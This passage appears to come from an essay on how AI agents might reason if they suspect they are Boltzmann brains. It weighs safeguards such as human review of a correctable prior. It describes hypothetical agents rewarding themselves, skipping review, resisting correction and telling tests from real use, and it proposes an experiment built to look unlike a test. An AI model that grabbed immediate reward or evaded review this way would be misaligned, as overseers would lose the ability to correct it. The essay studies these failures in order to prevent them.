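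Designers might prefer to exclude only the bridging hypothesis and let the agent believe in universe B. Carroll objects that this would require distinguishing observers fooled by unlikely data from observers who reasoned badly, which is hard to do. The objection has less force in engineering than in cosmology, because a designer only needs to give one machine a strong starting assumption that it has an ordinary history, not classify every observer in the universe. The machine's factory records are good evidence for that assumption.

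### Counting only choices that have effects

As another safeguard, designers could have the agent ignore every situation in which its choice makes no difference, as in the example of the runaway train. Applied strictly, this rule adds nothing to ordinary expected value reasoning, and it doesn't exclude a Boltzmann brain that can enjoy a pleasant thought.

To stop the agent from favoring immediate results, designers would have to go further and exclude situations in which the agent is about to stop existing. But this would also exclude some real emergencies. For example, a control system with half a second of power left could close a valve and perhaps save a building. A better rule would exclude situations in which the agent's actions have no lasting effects, regardless of whether the agent survives.

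The rule could also lead the agent to overlook real dangers to its own reasoning. It might ignore the possibility that its memory is corrupted because it may be unable to choose well in that case, just as it ignores the possibility of being a helpless brain. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that its memory is corrupted, and it can either go ahead with a job or pause for a check.

| | Memory sound (0.95) | Memory corrupted (0.05) | Expected value |
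|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Pause for a check | 95 | 0 | 90.25 |

If the agent ignores the second column, it goes ahead because 100 is more than 95, but if it includes the column, it pauses. A badly chosen rule can therefore make the agent overlook the danger. The strict rule avoids this because pausing and going ahead lead to different results when the memory is corrupted. The agent should check whether its options have different outcomes, even in situations where it can't trust its reasoning.

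Even that question can be hard for an agent that is part of its world. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It can end up taking the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring nothing. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. An agent that reasons this way could also prove that calling for help would make no difference.

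*Embedded Agency* gives another example, in which an agent almost always takes the left-hand path. It knows that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and make it go right, and that it would then do many other harmful things. If it goes left only because it associates going right with being damaged, its reasoning has failed. An agent that expects only faulty agents to report faults might likewise never report one.

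The rule also depends on what counts as the agent's choice. *Embedded Agency* points out that if two robots have the same program and the same experiences, each could regard itself as controlling both or only itself. Reducing Suffering recommends the first view, which lets an agent set aside most self-locating questions and weigh theories by their ordinary priors. But an agent that takes this view and sums its payoffs will count every linked Boltzmann brain as an effect of its choice. The safeguard therefore fails for this agent, which needs it most.

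Bostrom considered a temporary version of this safeguard. Designers would start an AI with a deliberately simple decision theory that ignored esoteric considerations, even some that might be legitimate, and the AI would later replace that theory with a better one. He left open whether this could work. An AI with a bad enough decision theory might never see a reason to replace it.

### Values outside the agent

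If an agent values only lasting outcomes in the world and gives no weight to any reward signal in its own memory, the possibility that it is a lone Boltzmann brain doesn't change its plans, as in the example of curing a disease. Designers wouldn't need to settle any question in cosmology before giving an agent these values.

But requiring outcomes to last would exclude some things that people want. A machine caring for the dying would see no value in relieving an hour of pain that left no trace. An agent that acts on its own credences needs only the weaker requirement that outcomes lie outside itself. A lone brain can't relieve anyone else's pain, so the agent can value an hour of a patient's comfort without gaining a reason to put the present ahead of the future. The designers would give up the agent's concern for its own experiences, which would be a real loss if it has experiences.

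An agent that sums over its copies needs a further limit. Universe B also contains vast numbers of copies in rooms and on planets that formed by fluctuation, where their actions do affect their surroundings. The shortest-lived of these surroundings are the most common, so the agent would favor the quickest results it values. Bounded utility prevents this by setting a maximum, C, on the total value the agent can assign to any one universe.

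Suppose a quick result is worth 6 and a slow one 10, as in the earlier examples, and that only the ordinary copy can complete the slow one. If q is the agent's credence in universe B, and the copies there bring the quick option up to the maximum, the agent prefers the quick result when

(1 − q) × 6 + q × C > 10

With q = 0.001, the slow result wins as long as the maximum, C, is below about 4,000, but with q = 0.5, C has to be below 14. A maximum that low would cause trouble in ordinary life, because an agent that had achieved one result worth 10 could gain at most 4 more from anything else, however many people it helped. Bounded utility therefore works well only with a fairly low credence in universe B. The maximum also limits the influence of tiny chances of affecting the far future, since a chance of r can never be worth more than r × C.

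Designers would also find it hard to specify exactly what the agent should value. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal refers to time. If its designers define time by the movements of a particular clock, the AI may conclude that it can change the time by moving the clock's hands. A goal about outcomes that last ten years would need a better definition of time. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem called an ontological crisis, in which the things an agent values turn out not to exist in its improved model of the world. An agent told to protect a bridge might later accept a cosmology with infinitely many copies of that bridge, so its designers would have to specify in advance what it should do in that case.

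### A prior that people can correct

The last safeguard is to keep an explicit record of the agent's main assumptions that people can read and change, and to require the agent to consult people before acting on an exotic conclusion about where it is. Bostrom describes a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky that could supply the starting assumptions. Programmers would give an AI certain statements with a high initial probability, and the AI would treat them as hypotheses it could revise. One of these statements could be "You are an ordinary machine with an ordinary history." Evidence could still change the agent's belief in this statement, which would be impossible if its opposite had a prior of zero.

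The agent also needs a test for when to consult someone. It could work out its best action twice, once normally and once ignoring both the possibility that it is a fluctuation and any fluctuated copies. If the answers differ, it stops and asks. Most beliefs about cosmology would never make the answers differ, and an agent that merely found universe B plausible could carry on working.

The agent might not ask if asking were just another option. A reply takes more than a second to arrive, so an agent that suspects it is a Boltzmann brain discounts the reply like any other later payoff. With the earlier payoffs of 6 for acting at once and 10 for a reviewed plan, the agent would stop waiting for the review once its credence that it is a Boltzmann brain passed 0.4. The safeguard would then fail when the agent had reached the conclusion that people most needed to check. Designers would have to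 put the requirement to ask in separate software that blocks the action, or make the agent ask while its credence is still low.

It might also resist correction. A corrigible agent allows, or even helps with, changes to itself when its goals give it a reason to prevent them. *Embedded Agency* lists how to build one as an open problem. Bostrom writes that an AI would need sensible beliefs before it became strong enough to stop its programmers from correcting it. The programmers would also have to find the belief that needs correcting. A neural network doesn't keep its credence about being ordinary in a labeled place, and its answer to a direct question may differ from what guides its actions.

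*Superintelligence 25*, a reading-group guide to this part of Bostrom's book, questions whether human review is feasible. Review may work for one AI with a team of programmers, but not for trillions of agents that are faster and smarter than a person. If a thousand agents each made one referral a day, and each referral took ten minutes to review, the work would occupy 21 people full-time. A million agents would need about 21,000 reviewers. The narrow test above would keep referrals rare, but reviewers would still face questions on which philosophers disagree.

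| Safeguard | Agent that can reward itself | Agent that sums over its copies | Can evidence or people correct a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero prior | Protected | Protected only at zero or absurdly close to it | Not by evidence |
| Counting only choices with effects | Protected only if the rule also excludes very short lives | Not protected if linked brains count | Only if the agent still notices its own faults |
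| Values outside the agent | Protected, because it no longer values the reward | Protected only with a low enough maximum | Beliefs stay open, but errors in values may not |
| Correctable prior and referral | Protected if it asks early enough | Protected if it asks early enough | Yes, while people can review it |

The last two safeguards work well together. If the agent gains nothing from an immediate reward, it has no reason to skip the review, and the review gives people a chance to notice badly defined values. Adding a zero prior would undo part of this because one set of conclusions could no longer be corrected.

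### How existing models answer

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model's plans change when it learns that Boltzmann brains may dominate. The closest evidence is an informal test in a forum post. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports the answers of seven models available in early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. All seven were "thirders", meaning they gave a probability of one third that the coin had landed heads.

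That answer usually goes with self-indication, which would make an agent that knew only its own experience almost certain that it was a brain in universe B. But a model can give the popular answer to a famous puzzle without applying the same reasoning to itself. The post relied on very few prompts, and its writer says that a proper study would run them thousands of times. The answers were also not very stable, since Claude could sometimes be persuaded of a different view, with 55% confidence, after reading a series of posts that argued for it.

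The blogger sphelps, in *Can Anthropic's Models Reason Anthropically*, put a self-locating question to Claude Opus 4.7 in a 2026 session. The model gave a credence of 0.35 that the conversation was an evaluation and not ordinary use. When asked to consider self-indication, it calculated that a naive version would imply 0.999, because testers ask such questions far more often than ordinary users do. It settled on 0.45, rejecting the higher figure on the grounds that testers would rarely bother to fake the months of detailed work records it could see.

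sphelps regards this as a real correction of a reasoning error. It may also have been compliance, since the prompt had invited the model to say that its first number was too low. The model's reason for stopping at 0.45 wouldn't help against Boltzmann brains either. A fake work history costs a tester effort, but every brain that shares the model's evidence has the same apparent records already. More encouragingly, the model said that being unable to tell a test from ordinary use was a reason to behave the same way in both.

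*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic experiment on a related question. The researchers tell a model that an identical deployment exists elsewhere, with the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and ask the model whether it considers that deployment to be itself. They also ask whether it would approve a copy that did nothing to improve performance on the task. The answers could indicate whether the model is likely to choose for all its copies together, which affects its plans more than its answer to Sleeping Beauty does.

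### A test for a shortened horizon

Researchers could test for the collapse directly by changing what a model believes about cosmology and measuring its choices between early and late payoffs. A method for the second part already exists. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes making a model choose between two rewards with different delays, and assumes that it picks the one with the higher value of

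V(t) = λ(t) × r(t)

where r is the reward and λ is the weight the model gives to that delay. From many such choices, researchers can estimate λ and check whether it stays the same in different contexts.

For an agent that suspects it is a Boltzmann brain, λ would be 1 for an immediate reward and (1 − p) × δ^t for a reward at a later time t. Here p is the agent's credence that it is a Boltzmann brain, and δ reflects ordinary impatience or risk. The collapse would appear as a fall in (1 − p), with δ unchanged. The table shows the choices this predicts for an agent with no other impatience.

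| What the agent believes | Immediate payoff worth as much as 10 tomorrow | Payoff tomorrow worth as much as 10 thirty days later |
|---|---|---|
| There are no Boltzmann brains | 10 | 10 |
| It has a 50% chance of being one | 5 | 10 |
| It has a 90% chance of being one | 1 | 10 |
| It has a 1% chance of ending each day | 9.9 | 7.4 |

The last row is a control, since both columns should change if the model only becomes more pessimistic about the future. Another control would describe an equally strange universe full of distant observers with accurate memories. Reward sizes should stay the same throughout. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that people discount large rewards less steeply than small ones, and a model trained on human writing might do so too.

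A better version would give an agent a long task and a way to raise its own score immediately, because a model that goes along with a premise in hypothetical choices may not act on it. The description of the universe would appear in a document the agent had to read for the task, since a direct question about Boltzmann brains would look like a test. In the session that sphelps describes, the model named the question as the strongest sign that it was being evaluated.

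If 2% of agents in such an experiment took the immediate score after reading about an ordinary universe and 6% did so after reading about domination, researchers would need nearly 400 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also ask separate copies of the model for their credence that they are Boltzmann brains. If that credence stays near zero, researchers can't infer from unchanged choices what the agent would do if it took the possibility seriously.

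The same experiment could compare the safeguards. An agent with a prior of zero should pass easily, since no document can make it believe in domination. Researchers would therefore also have to ask how the agent explained the document, since it might have concluded that someone forged it.
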